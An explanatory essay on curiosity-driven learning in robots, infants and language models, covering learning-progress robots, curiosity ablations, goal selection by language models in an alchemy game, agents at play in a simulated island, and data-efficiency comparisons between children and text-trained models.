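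3. Each region has its own predictor, which guesses an outcome from the most similar stored experience, and its own list of past errors.
4. The program computes each region's learning progress by comparing the average error now with the average 15 attempts earlier. Each average covers about 25 attempts.
5. The robot considers a set of possible actions and usually takes the one that falls in the region with the most recent progress. Now and then it acts at random.

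The team first tried the program on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that reacted to the robot's sounds. At some pitches the toy moved at random. At others it jumped to the robot, which was easy to predict. At the rest it stood still, so its distance from the robot depended in a more complicated way on how the robot drove. After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the easy pitches. It later moved to the complicated ones, and it hardly ever chose the random ones.

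Oudeyer and colleagues then compared how well three versions of the robot learned to predict the complicated situations. A robot that sought prediction error wasted much of its time where there was nothing to learn. A robot that acted at random led at first, because a third of its sounds happened to be useful. The curious robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions, and over 100 runs it reached its final level about 2.6 times sooner. In a typical run, though, its final error was only slightly lower, at 0.090 compared with the random robot's 0.096.

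In the Playground Experiment, the researchers put an AIBO, Sony's dog-shaped robot, on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a front leg, or crouch and bite. Its three yes-or-no sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The researchers didn't program it to know that biting works only on a toy it is facing, or that it must look at a toy to detect that its blow has set the toy swinging.

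In the run that the paper describes most fully, the robot began with random actions and almost never bit or hit anything. It then spent a period just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, and then it bashed in all directions, mostly at nothing. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. Then it bit the toy that could be bitten, and finally it bashed the one that could be bashed, often succeeding at both.

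A run on the real robot took hours, so the team recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them, and ran it 200 times. In every run the robot reached a period of repeated successful biting, and in 78% it did the same with bashing. In 34% of runs, all the stages came in the expected order, with looking first and misdirected attempts before successful ones. In one of the other runs, the robot concentrated on bashing before biting. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this variation to that among babies, most of whom sit before they crawl, though some crawl first.

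The stages appeared without a timetable, as the strong reading of Oudeyer's later argument requires, but the designers strongly influenced their order. Looking has two adjustable settings, biting three and bashing four, so the robot mostly went from the simplest movement to the most complex, and the designers had decided how complex each one was. They also let everything on the mat come to rest before each new action, which made the world much easier to learn.

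Later work let robots choose their goals. In *Active learning and artificial curiosity for fast lifelong learning of sensorimotor skills*, a summary on his website, Oudeyer reports that robots learned some tasks orders of magnitude faster when they picked the goals on which their skill was improving fastest. These tasks included walking in every direction on four legs and controlling a fishing rod. He also reports that learning progress beats rewards for novelty or surprise in large, realistic settings. But WorldLLM, a program that explores a simulated world and uses a language model to revise hypotheses about it, did best with prediction error. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that the version with learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The advantage of learning progress depends on noise in the environment and on enough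 repetition to measure a trend.

### Do people follow their own progress?

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, studied when seven- and eight-month-old babies look away from a display. In their first experiment, 42 babies watched a patterned box open and close on a screen, sometimes showing a toy. The chance of a toy appearing ranged from 0 to 100% across displays. Each display ran until the baby looked away for one second.

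The researchers used a simple model that counts past events to measure how surprising each new event was. If the toy has appeared four times out of four, the model gives a fifth appearance a probability of 5/6 and an empty box 1/6. The information in an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so another appearance carries about 0.26 bits and an empty box about 2.6. Babies were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high information, and least likely at around 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 42%.

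The effect in that experiment was small and only just statistically significant. It was much larger in a second experiment, in which 30 babies watched three boxes, each with a different toy. For each unit of squared distance from average surprise, measured in standard deviations, the chance of looking away rose by 5% in the first experiment. In the second, it rose by 31% or 43%, depending on whether the model took the order of events into account.

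These babies behaved like learners that track their own progress, but a simple preference for medium surprise would produce the same behavior. A baby with that preference doesn't need to notice whether her guesses are improving. Kidd and colleagues did not test whether the babies learned more from the events they watched. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* describes a change that also fits both explanations, since a person who knows more finds harder material only moderately surprising.

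Experiments in which people choose between activities address the question more directly. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let adults move freely among four learning activities of different difficulty, one of them impossible to learn. People used their success rate to avoid activities that were too easy, but the models that best matched their choices also included learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were making more progress there. When people moved on, both the progress they expected and the novelty of the new environment influenced where they went.

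Children seem to do something similar by the age of four. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 Dutch children played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where a character would hide next. The characters followed predictable but noisy patterns, and a child could switch to another character at any time. The children tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Those who gave more weight to progress also learned better.

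People seem to use something like learning progress, mixed with novelty and a sense of their own competence. However, none of these studies removed anybody's curiosity, and learning well might lead people to care about progress rather than the reverse, since children who learn quickly have more progress to notice. To find out whether a learner needs curiosity, researchers would have to build the same learner without it.

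### Robots with the curiosity switched off

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained simulated robots to follow spoken-style commands such as "push red cube". Each robot looked like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a two-jointed arm, a 16-by-16-pixel camera and 16 touch sensors. Each command combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, giving 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robots on 60 commands and tested them on the other 120.

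In each trial the robot faced two objects and had 30 steps to carry out the command. It earned a reward if it succeeded. A tutor's voice also named any goal the robot happened to achieve, even if nobody had asked for it, so a robot that bumped into a blue pole while looking for a red one still learned some words. The complete reward was

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{command}} + \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[q \,\|\, p\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}$$

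where $\mathcal{H}$ measures how varied the robot's movements are, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set the weight of each bonus. The middle term is the curiosity. The distribution $p$ describes what the robot believes about its hidden situation before an observation, $q$ describes what it believes afterwards, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the observation has moved it. Suppose the robot gives even odds that a distant object is a pillar or a pole, and a closer look shifts this to 90% and 10%. The bonus is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If the look changes nothing, the bonus is zero.

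The robot's world model learns to minimize this quantity, while the part that chooses actions learns to maximize it. The robot therefore seeks out experiences that change its beliefs, and each experience becomes less rewarding as the model learns to predict it.

Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots at each of three levels of curiosity, for 60,000 rounds. Some had no curiosity bonus. Some had one for what they saw and felt, and some had one for the tutor's voice as well. Robots did better with each step up:

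| Robots | Rounds of training | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|---|
| Full curiosity | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| No curiosity | 60,000 | 41% |
| No curiosity | 120,000 | 80.8% |

The robots without curiosity nearly caught up with the curious ones when given twice the practice. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity is "not strictly necessary" for this kind of generalisation and mainly speeds up learning. A standard reinforcement learning program with a memory but no world model did much worse than the curious robots, even after tuning, so learning to predict may matter more here than seeking surprises.

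The curious robots also developed in steps. They first succeeded only on commands they had trained on, and generalised later. They learned to push an object left or right more slowly than they learned the other four actions, but learned those four at about the same speed, so simple actions did not always come before complex ones. Halfway through training, a robot's internal representation of the verbs was partly mixed up with the colours. By the end, the verbs were arranged in the same way for every colour. In another test, robots saw only the first moment of a trial and had to imagine the rest. A fully trained robot could still touch the top of a yellow pillar, while the same robot halfway through training moved towards an object that wasn't there.

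A second experiment reduced the vocabulary to four verbs, four colours and three shapes, and the robots again trained on a third of the possible commands, of which there were now 48. Even with full curiosity, success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% to 29%, although the robots learned the trained ones just as well. One likely reason is that each verb appeared in only about four training commands, compared with about ten for the large vocabulary, so the robots had less chance to learn what a verb means apart from the objects that came with it.

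In a third experiment the tutor swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" counted as a success only if the robot went near the green pole, and "be near green pole" only if it watched the magenta pillar. Nine of the ten robots got better at these exceptions, then worse, then better again. Children learning English often do the same with irregular verbs, saying "went", later "goed", and finally "went" again. The robots' internal representations explain the dip. Midway through, the robots represented the exceptions like the regular commands, and later they represented them separately. By the end they succeeded on the exceptions 51% of the time on average, with individual scores from 5% to 90%. The parallel with children is striking, but it isn't evidence for curiosity, because the experiment had no group without it. Tinker and colleagues note that neural networks that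 learned English past tenses in the 1980s and 1990s produced similar curves without any exploration.

### Necessary for what?

Tinker and colleagues' result depends on how easily a robot can succeed by accident. Their arena held only two objects, a trial took 30 steps, and the tutor named every accidental success, so a robot without curiosity could still learn from random actions. By contrast, if a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts ($4^{10} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$). A learner rewarded only at the end has almost nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. A bonus for reaching each unfamiliar stage gives it something to learn from after the first correct choice. Agent57 had a novelty reward for this reason, to help with Atari games where points come rarely.

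When a learner has limited time, learning faster can also increase what it achieves in the end. A simulation can be trained for twice as long with more electricity, but a child can't repeat early childhood, and a household robot's motors wear out. The case for adding curiosity is strongest for learners with a fixed lifetime, because they may need the extra speed. It is weaker for a developer who can buy more computing or already has good data for the skill.

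The experiment also can't show how much curiosity matters for a learner that has other help. Tinker and colleagues point out that their robots had no inborn preferences, no earlier months of play and no caregiver who adjusted the lessons, while children have all of these. A good teacher might make curiosity less important by picking the right next task for the child, or more important if a curious child gets more out of a teacher, for example by asking questions, which the robots couldn't do with their tutor.

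### Which potion would you like to make?

Language models learned most of what they know without curiosity, because people chose their data and goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when models have to pick goals themselves. They compared 175 people who had played an alchemy game with five language models that each played a text version 50 times.

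The game offered six potions. Each had one correct recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients, and some recipes helped players learn others. After a short practice, players made 144 attempts, choosing a potion to try for before each one. They then took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones, whose recipes they could work out from the others. Players earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them all came mostly from their own interest. Molinaro, Oudeyer and others had earlier analysed the same people's choices and concluded that learning progress drove those choices.

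| | Correct while choosing freely | Correct on the surprise test | Chose the same potion again | Potions pursued, in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |

The paper measures variety by the entropy of a player's choices. The last column converts that entropy into the number of potions that would produce it if the player chose each equally often. A player who tried all six equally often would score 6.

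Most people worked on nearly all the potions, learned them gradually and then rehearsed them in turn. Many went through possible recipes in a fixed order, so they only had to remember their place. GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and made it again and again. It looked better than people until the test, where its median score was 17%, or one potion in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always favoured the first potion on the list and mostly failed to make it. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, moved among the potions without learning much. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro chose goals much as people do and learned almost every recipe, though its 50 runs resembled one another far more than 50 people would.

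When Molinaro and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step, Qwen's test score rose from 19% to 38% and it repeated itself less, but GPT-5 still made the same potion 98% of the time and scored 32%. Prompting the models to act like a student earning course credit changed little. Renaming the potions as acrobatic moves raised Claude's success rate when choosing freely from 7% to 45%, so the original wording partly explained its poor result. The researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the original game in a web browser, as people had. It kept choosing the same potion and the same ingredients whether or not they worked, and scored 18% on the test. Its handling of the screen may have contributed to this. In a different game, about when to give up a goal that no longer brings rewards, Gemini and Qwen persisted about as long as people did, GPT-5 persisted longer, and Claude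 almost never gave up.

Some models may have repeated themselves because of the instructions. They were asked which potion they would like to create and told whether the flask filled, but they weren't asked to learn anything. A model that training has rewarded for success may treat filling the flask as the goal. But people got much the same instructions and explored anyway. Gemini's behaviour also shows that a model trained on text can choose goals well without a built-in curiosity reward, so the repetition isn't an inevitable result of that training. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

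### Sampling, or playing?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues think "curiosity" is the wrong word for what today's agents do. One of them is Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed curiosity rewards for machines in the early 1990s. A language model in use is a fixed function from a text to probabilities for the next token. Raising the randomness, trying many answers or searching a tree of possibilities changes how software draws from those probabilities, but not what the model expects of the world. They would reserve the word for agents that meet four conditions:

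1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve because of what it observes during the task.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window.

For open-ended curiosity, they add a fifth condition, that the agent must choose what to investigate. They count WorldLLM among the few systems that meet the other four conditions, and they find none that meets all five.

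One could reply that a model's predictions improve as its context fills with observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but say that it doesn't make an agent look for informative actions and that the improvement is lost when the context is cleared. Part of the dispute is about wording, but they also propose tests that could settle it for a given agent. In one, the agent chooses between two actions that are equally useful for the task, one of which is more informative. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when an experimenter removes whatever signal is supposed to make the agent curious.

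Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, reached a more generous verdict. They connected coding assistants to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left each one there for 30 hours without a task. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the agent's context, but the agent kept its own notes. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 climbed, built towers, laid out pictures in cubes, and made up versions of basketball and bowling. They also set themselves pointless rules, such as circling a monument by jumping from block to block without touching the ground. One agent drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive hours.

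Some of this behaviour is close to what Amayuelas and colleagues ask for. After noticing that a cube thrown in mid-jump flew unusually far, one agent reasoned that the cube had inherited the agent's speed. It predicted that a cube thrown while falling would go less far, and found that it did. The designers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this trick. An agent of the same sort carelessly concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no aerodynamics.

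The experience helped on some later tasks. Cloos and colleagues gave the thirteen agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with newcomers. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, against 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the thirteen built more than two towers of five blocks, against two of the newcomers. The experienced agents did no better at building a single tall tower, and two of them did worse than any newcomer. One weak builder had wrongly written in its notes that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it improved when the researchers deleted the note.

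The source of the playfulness is less clear. The thirteen agents had a file that described them as curious, easily bored and keen to explore. The team ran five more without the file and with a shorter prompt, but the agents that later took the tests had all been told to be curious. Sonnet 4.5, which hardly explored in the alchemy game, also showed signs of play on the island, though far fewer than Opus 4.7. A description in a prompt can apparently have some of the effect that a reward has in Oudeyer's robots, by drawing on what the model learned from text about curious people.

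The test also did not separate the effect of choosing activities from the effect of practising them. The newcomers had spent no time on the island, so the thirteen agents may have gained simply from handling cubes for 30 hours. To find out whether choosing mattered, the researchers could have another group spend 30 hours carrying out the activities the first group chose, in the same order.

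## What do a child's body, caregivers and own experience contribute?

The agents on the simulated island had learned about rocks from text before they picked one up, because they had trained on more words than any child will ever hear. A child has to learn about rocks and the word "rock" together. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that people say between 100,000 and a million words a month to or near a child, depending on the home.

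| Learner | Language input |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens |
| Some K2-Horizon models (2026) | about 22 trillion tokens |

The K2-Horizon models trained on about 370,000 times as much language as a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard. Yet even children in the quietest homes learn to talk, and can pick up the rules of a new board game at school. Frank told an interviewer in August 2026 that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. He said that if you train GPT-2, an early language model, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

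Frank offers three explanations for the gap between children and models, and all three could be true. Evolution may have prepared the brain, as Lake's group thought. Children also see, touch and hear the things that words refer to, and much of the speech they hear comes from people who are responding to them. Frank adds that part of the gap may come from testing, because psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while engineers give models hard tasks without help.

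### Counting bytes instead of words

LeCun thinks the table counts the wrong thing. In July 2026 he told a Paris conference that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than the biggest chatbot, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A Chinese news report in November, ITHome (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, gives his arithmetic. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, and each takes about three bytes to store. Over the 16,000 waking hours of a child's first four years, her optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

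$$\text{text: } (20\text{ to }30)\times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens} \times 3\ \text{bytes} = 60\text{ to }90\ \text{TB}$$

$$\text{sight: } 16{,}000\ \text{h} \times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h} \times 2\ \text{MB/s} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

LeCun rounds both a young child's sensory input and a language model's training text to 100 terabytes, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Equal totals give little support for that conclusion, so his case rests on the kind of data. He thinks text records only a narrow, abstract part of what people know and is a poor way to learn about physics or space. The estimate is better evidence against the view that children learn from very little data.

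The figure for sight is uncertain. In a 2024 post, LeCun assumed that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries ten bytes a second, for a total of about 1,000 terabytes. His current figure amounts to one byte a second per fibre. Much of the visual data is also repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next, while a writer has chosen every word of a book. LeCun has long answered that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy, because a learner can only predict what is partly predictable.

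A brain may also use little of what reaches it. Mohapatra (2026), in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, put filters that imitate a baby's immature eyes in front of a small prediction network. At the newborn stage, nobody could read a toy's position from what the network had learned ($R^2 = 0.00$, where 1 would be perfect), although a network trained directly on the same blurred input reached 0.57, so the input did contain the information. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's total. The amount a child learns from must be somewhere between 72 megabytes and LeCun's total, but nobody knows where.

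The most damaging objection to LeCun's argument is that people blind from birth learn to talk, reason and get around with no useful data from the optic nerve. LeCun could reply that touch and hearing also teach them about the physical world, and this seems right. But then he can't base the argument on how many bytes vision supplies, and has to explain what the senses and the body provide that text doesn't.

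### What the body does for free

The mechanical legs that Oudeyer cited, which walk down a slope with no computer, move like two linked pendulums. The leg on the ground tips forward over its foot while the other swings through beneath the hip. The legs lose a little energy at each landing and regain the same amount by moving downhill. If a bump makes one step too long, the following steps gradually return to the normal length without a controller.

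In 2005 Steven Collins, Andy Ruina, Russ Tedrake and Martijn Wisse described three robots that added small motors to legs of this kind so that they could walk on level ground. A standard way to compare walkers is to divide the energy used, $E$, by weight times distance:

$$c = \frac{E}{m\,g\,d}$$

A person scores about 0.2, and so did the robot from Cornell University. The team estimated 3.2 for Asimo, Honda's humanoid of the time, which controlled every joint precisely. Another of the robots, MIT's Toddler, learned to walk in about 20 minutes of trial and error on its own hardware. It learned so fast partly because its program controlled only the ankles, and the hips swung by themselves.

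Computing power can also replace a well-designed body. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot whose legs would not have walked down a slope unaided. They ran thousands of simulated copies at once on a single GPU, and the robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. The skill carried over to the real machine. A helpful body reduces the practice a learner needs, which matters more to a child than to an engineer with a good simulator.

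The body may also determine what a learner practises. Yasunori Yamada and colleagues (2010) simulated a fetus whose sensors are spread unevenly over the body, as a person's are. Oudeyer reports that this uneven spread, together with simple rules for how connections between neurons change, led the fetus to touch its face with its hands and later to look at its hands. Roughly, a hand that drifts onto the face sets off many sensors at once, which strengthens the active connections and makes the movement more likely to recur. The simulated fetus doesn't need a built-in wish to find its face. As with the babbling simulations, a real fetus may develop the behaviour in another way.

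### Short arms and large toys

Once babies can sit and hold things, their bodies also affect what they see. A toddler's arms are short, so the toy in her hand fills much of her view, while her father sees a whole table of toys, each taking up little of his view.

Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, measures this with eye trackers on children and parents. The headgear has a camera pointing at each eye and a third pointing outwards, according to *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026). Families play in a laboratory fitted out as a flat, with nearly 30 cameras in the walls and ceiling.

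In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), Sven Bambach, David Crandall, Linda Smith and Yu tested whether a toddler's view is better for learning than a parent's. They recorded toddlers and parents playing together with 24 toys, and used eye-tracking data to keep each image sharp where the person was looking and blurred elsewhere, as the eye does. They then trained the same kind of image network on either the toddlers' or the parents' views, and tested it on clean pictures of the toys. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys significantly better. The toddlers' data had many large, clear views of each toy, along with more unusual and more varied views.

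The parents had been in the same room with the same toys, so the difference came from how each person used their eyes, head and hands. The networks only received pictures that the toddlers or parents had selected this way, and the toddlers' selection was better. The result therefore supports active looking as a way of getting good data, but it does not show whether a learner has to do the looking itself.

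### Someone who answers

Adults also improve the data by naming what a child is already looking at and by responding when she speaks. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested how much the response matters in *Skype Me!* (2014). They taught new verbs to 36 toddlers between 24 and 30 months old in one of three ways:

| Lesson | Did the adult respond to this child? | Did the children learn the verbs? |
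|---|---|---|
| In person | yes | yes |
| Live video call | yes | yes |
| Recording of a video call with another child | no | no |

The toddlers learned from the live call, so the screen can't have been the problem. The recording gave the same kind of lesson, with similar questions and pauses, but the pauses fitted someone else's answers. With only 12 children per lesson, the experiment can show a large effect but can't measure its size precisely. It also can't show whether a response helps a child work out what the adult means, or whether she simply stops paying attention to an adult who ignores her answers.

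Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003) had nine-month-old American babies spend 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. Afterwards the babies could tell apart Mandarin sounds that English doesn't distinguish. Babies who saw or heard the same speakers and materials only in recordings showed no measurable learning. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues have built findings like these into a general framework. According to Technology Networks, the framework attributes children's advantage over text-trained models to active, social learning with all the senses.

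### Networks that learn from one child's recordings

If babies can't learn speech sounds from a recording, it is surprising how much a neural network can learn from one. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by a boy called Sam between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. It included over 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*.

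Their network turns each frame into a vector $v$ and each utterance into a vector $u$, and learns to make the two similar when they occurred together. The loss for one frame is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\,v\cdot u}}{\sum_j e^{\,v\cdot u_j}}$$

where $u$ is what somebody said at that moment and the sum runs over a batch of utterances $u_j$ that includes it. Suppose a frame shows a ball, its own utterance ("get the ball") scores 3, and two utterances from other moments score 1 each. The network gives the true pairing a probability of $20.1/25.5 \approx 0.79$, so the loss is about 0.24. Training lowers it by raising the first score and reducing the others. One frame can't show which word in the sentence means the ball, but over many frames "ball" keeps turning up with round things and "get" doesn't.

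In the main test, the network matched a word to one of four pictures from Sam's own footage. It chose correctly about 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. A much larger network, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, scored about 67%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled which utterances went with which frames, the smaller network's score fell almost to chance. It also did much worse on photographs of objects that Sam had never seen, scoring about 35% across 64 categories, where guessing would again give 25%.

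Scientific American took the result to show that a learner doesn't need preprogrammed assumptions to pick up word meanings quickly from little data, which is true for some meanings. The test covered words for things that a picture can show, such as balls and cars. It didn't cover verbs, which toddlers in Roseberry's study learned only from an adult who responded to them. The network also received transcripts, in which someone had already divided the speech into words.

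Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, both members of Vong's team, later trained vision networks on 200 hours of one child's video without any words. On average, the best of them did about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data as Vong's team had, from three children instead of one. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to link words with objects, so the earlier result was not unique to Sam.

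The largest project of this kind, the First 1,000 Days, put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes for up to 14 hours a day. It collected about 1.18 million hours of recordings of 17 children, as Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, describe. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, a study that *Science* published in November, then trained one speech network for each of eight of these children on the speech around that child, from 6 to 27 million words. It worked like this:

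1. Software transcribed the speech and a synthesiser read it out again in clean voices, without background noise.
2. One part of the network sorted the sound into 512 kinds of unit, each 20 milliseconds long.
3. Another part learned to predict the next unit. When it could confidently predict nearly the whole of a word, in at least 15 places, the researchers counted the word as learned.
4. The recordings arrived in their original order, one day at a time. After each day the network replayed speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones.

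The network of a girl called Coral learned 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English by about 15 months. When she was 12 months old, her parents reported that she understood 97 of the 649 words on a standard list, and the curve fitted to her network's progress gave 91. On average, the eight children's networks reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the children themselves.

This agreement in timing is less impressive than it looks. The team used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often each network updated its weights, and the age at which she knew about half of the list to set when word learning took off. After these adjustments, a network's timing could hardly have been months out. Its "understanding" of a word was only the ability to predict the word's sound. Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* that it did not learn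 what any word means. Raviv's network found the words without learning any meanings, whereas Vong's learned meanings for words it was given ready-made.

Without replay, Coral's network had learned no words by her second birthday. It needed about 25 to 30 passes through each day's speech, counting the first hearing. If a brain does the same, replaying eight hours of speech 24 times would take 192 hours at normal speed, so a child who sleeps for 12 hours would have to replay it 16 times faster than she heard it. Rats replay their runs through a maze up to about 20 times faster than real time, so the rate is conceivable, but the replay would fill all 12 hours.

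The other ablation reduced the amount of speech. Coral's network learned nearly the whole list in two years when it heard all the speech, up to eight hours a day. With 2.6 hours a day it learned 80 words, and with slightly less than one hour it learned none. At the roughly 3,500 words an hour measured in these homes, one hour a day is about 100,000 words a month, which is Frank's figure for the children who hear the least, and they still learn to talk. Unless the network could learn from less speech with other settings, it needs much more speech than a child does, even though the speech it hears is cleaner. Vision, touch and people who respond are the obvious candidates to explain the difference.

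### Child-sized text

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how far better training can make up for less text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. At Coral's rate, that is about one or ten years of listening. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the first collections was developmentally plausible, meaning close to what a child would hear. The rest included Wikipedia.

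A model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as much language as a child receives. In the competition's first round, the winning entries scored higher on its own tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many of these tests check whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. This is consistent with Frank's remark about GPT-2, because a model can pass such tests and still be unable to produce sensible text.

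The winning methods draw little on how children learn. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the best entry on language tasks in the 2025 round's 10-million-word track used masked training. In this method, the network fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, as in "the child pressed the ___ and the light came on", whereas a listener hears the words in order. The winning entry also changed which words were hidden as training went on. Other strong entries combined masking with ordinary next-word prediction. In July 2026, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reported on 18 teams, and the winners of all three tracks also used networks that use text in both directions.

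More childlike training methods have done badly. One BabyLM track let a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, and another added images. According to the organisers' call for the latest round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no interactive entry had beaten the ordinary track and no entry with images had beaten the organisers' own baselines, so they merged the tracks. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a small model communicative. Speech addressed to children also doesn't seem to be a uniquely good training text.

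This counts against the hope that adding a teacher or pictures to a text predictor will make it learn as efficiently as a child. It is weaker evidence about real caregivers, because the teacher in these experiments was another language model that exchanged text with its pupil, and neither had objects to point at. The 2026 round also includes tests that bear more directly on children. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes one that tracks how quickly a model comes to expect each word during training and compares the curves with data on when children learn the word.

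### Infancy as pretraining

Human babies stay helpless for much longer than most young animals. In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024), Rhodri Cusack, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Christine Charvet aligned the main events of brain development across species. The human newborn's brain did not look especially immature next to those of animals that are helpless for a shorter time. This challenges the usual explanation, that human babies are born with unusually immature brains because a mother's body can't carry them any longer. They suggest that the helpless months do the same job as pretraining, so a baby shows few skills at first but later learns particular ones quickly.

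Cusack's group scanned more than 100 awake two-month-olds and found that their visual cortex already responded differently to different categories of object, long before they could handle or name them. Saber Sheybani and colleagues (2023) trained networks on head-camera video from infants of different ages and got the best results when they started with video from the youngest. They traced the benefit to the slow, simple views of babies who hardly move. Early months without clear vision can also have lasting effects. Children born with dense cataracts that surgeons removed at between two and six months still had trouble years later telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the features.

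The cataract result shows that the brain needs visual input early. A critical period for faces and a general phase of pretraining would explain it equally well. To favour pretraining, researchers would need evidence that the early months speed up many unrelated kinds of learning.

Raz and Saxe object to the comparison because babies control their gaze from birth. This objection also applies to Cusack's version, but it is less serious there. A baby whose limbs are still helpless can actively direct her gaze, and an adult who carries her around and talks to her is also selecting data for her. The pretraining claim is about what the learning is for, so it is compatible with a baby helping to choose the data.

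### Why a recording can't settle it

Vong's network learned passively, from recordings that Sam's own activity had shaped. The camera turned with his head, he picked up the toys that filled the frame, and the people around him often talked about what he was doing. If the network succeeds, its success could be taken to show that good data are enough or that Sam's activity made the data good. If it fails on new photographs, the failure could be attributed to the missing 99% of his waking hours or to the network's inability to handle objects itself. More hours of the same kind of recording would not show which account is right.

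Researchers could more easily test whether activity produces better data by training one network on footage from a child's head camera, one on footage from her parent's and one on footage from a fixed camera in the corner, with the same number of hours from the same room. Yu's laboratory has all three kinds of camera. Bambach's study was a version of this test without the fixed camera, and training on the child's view gave better results.

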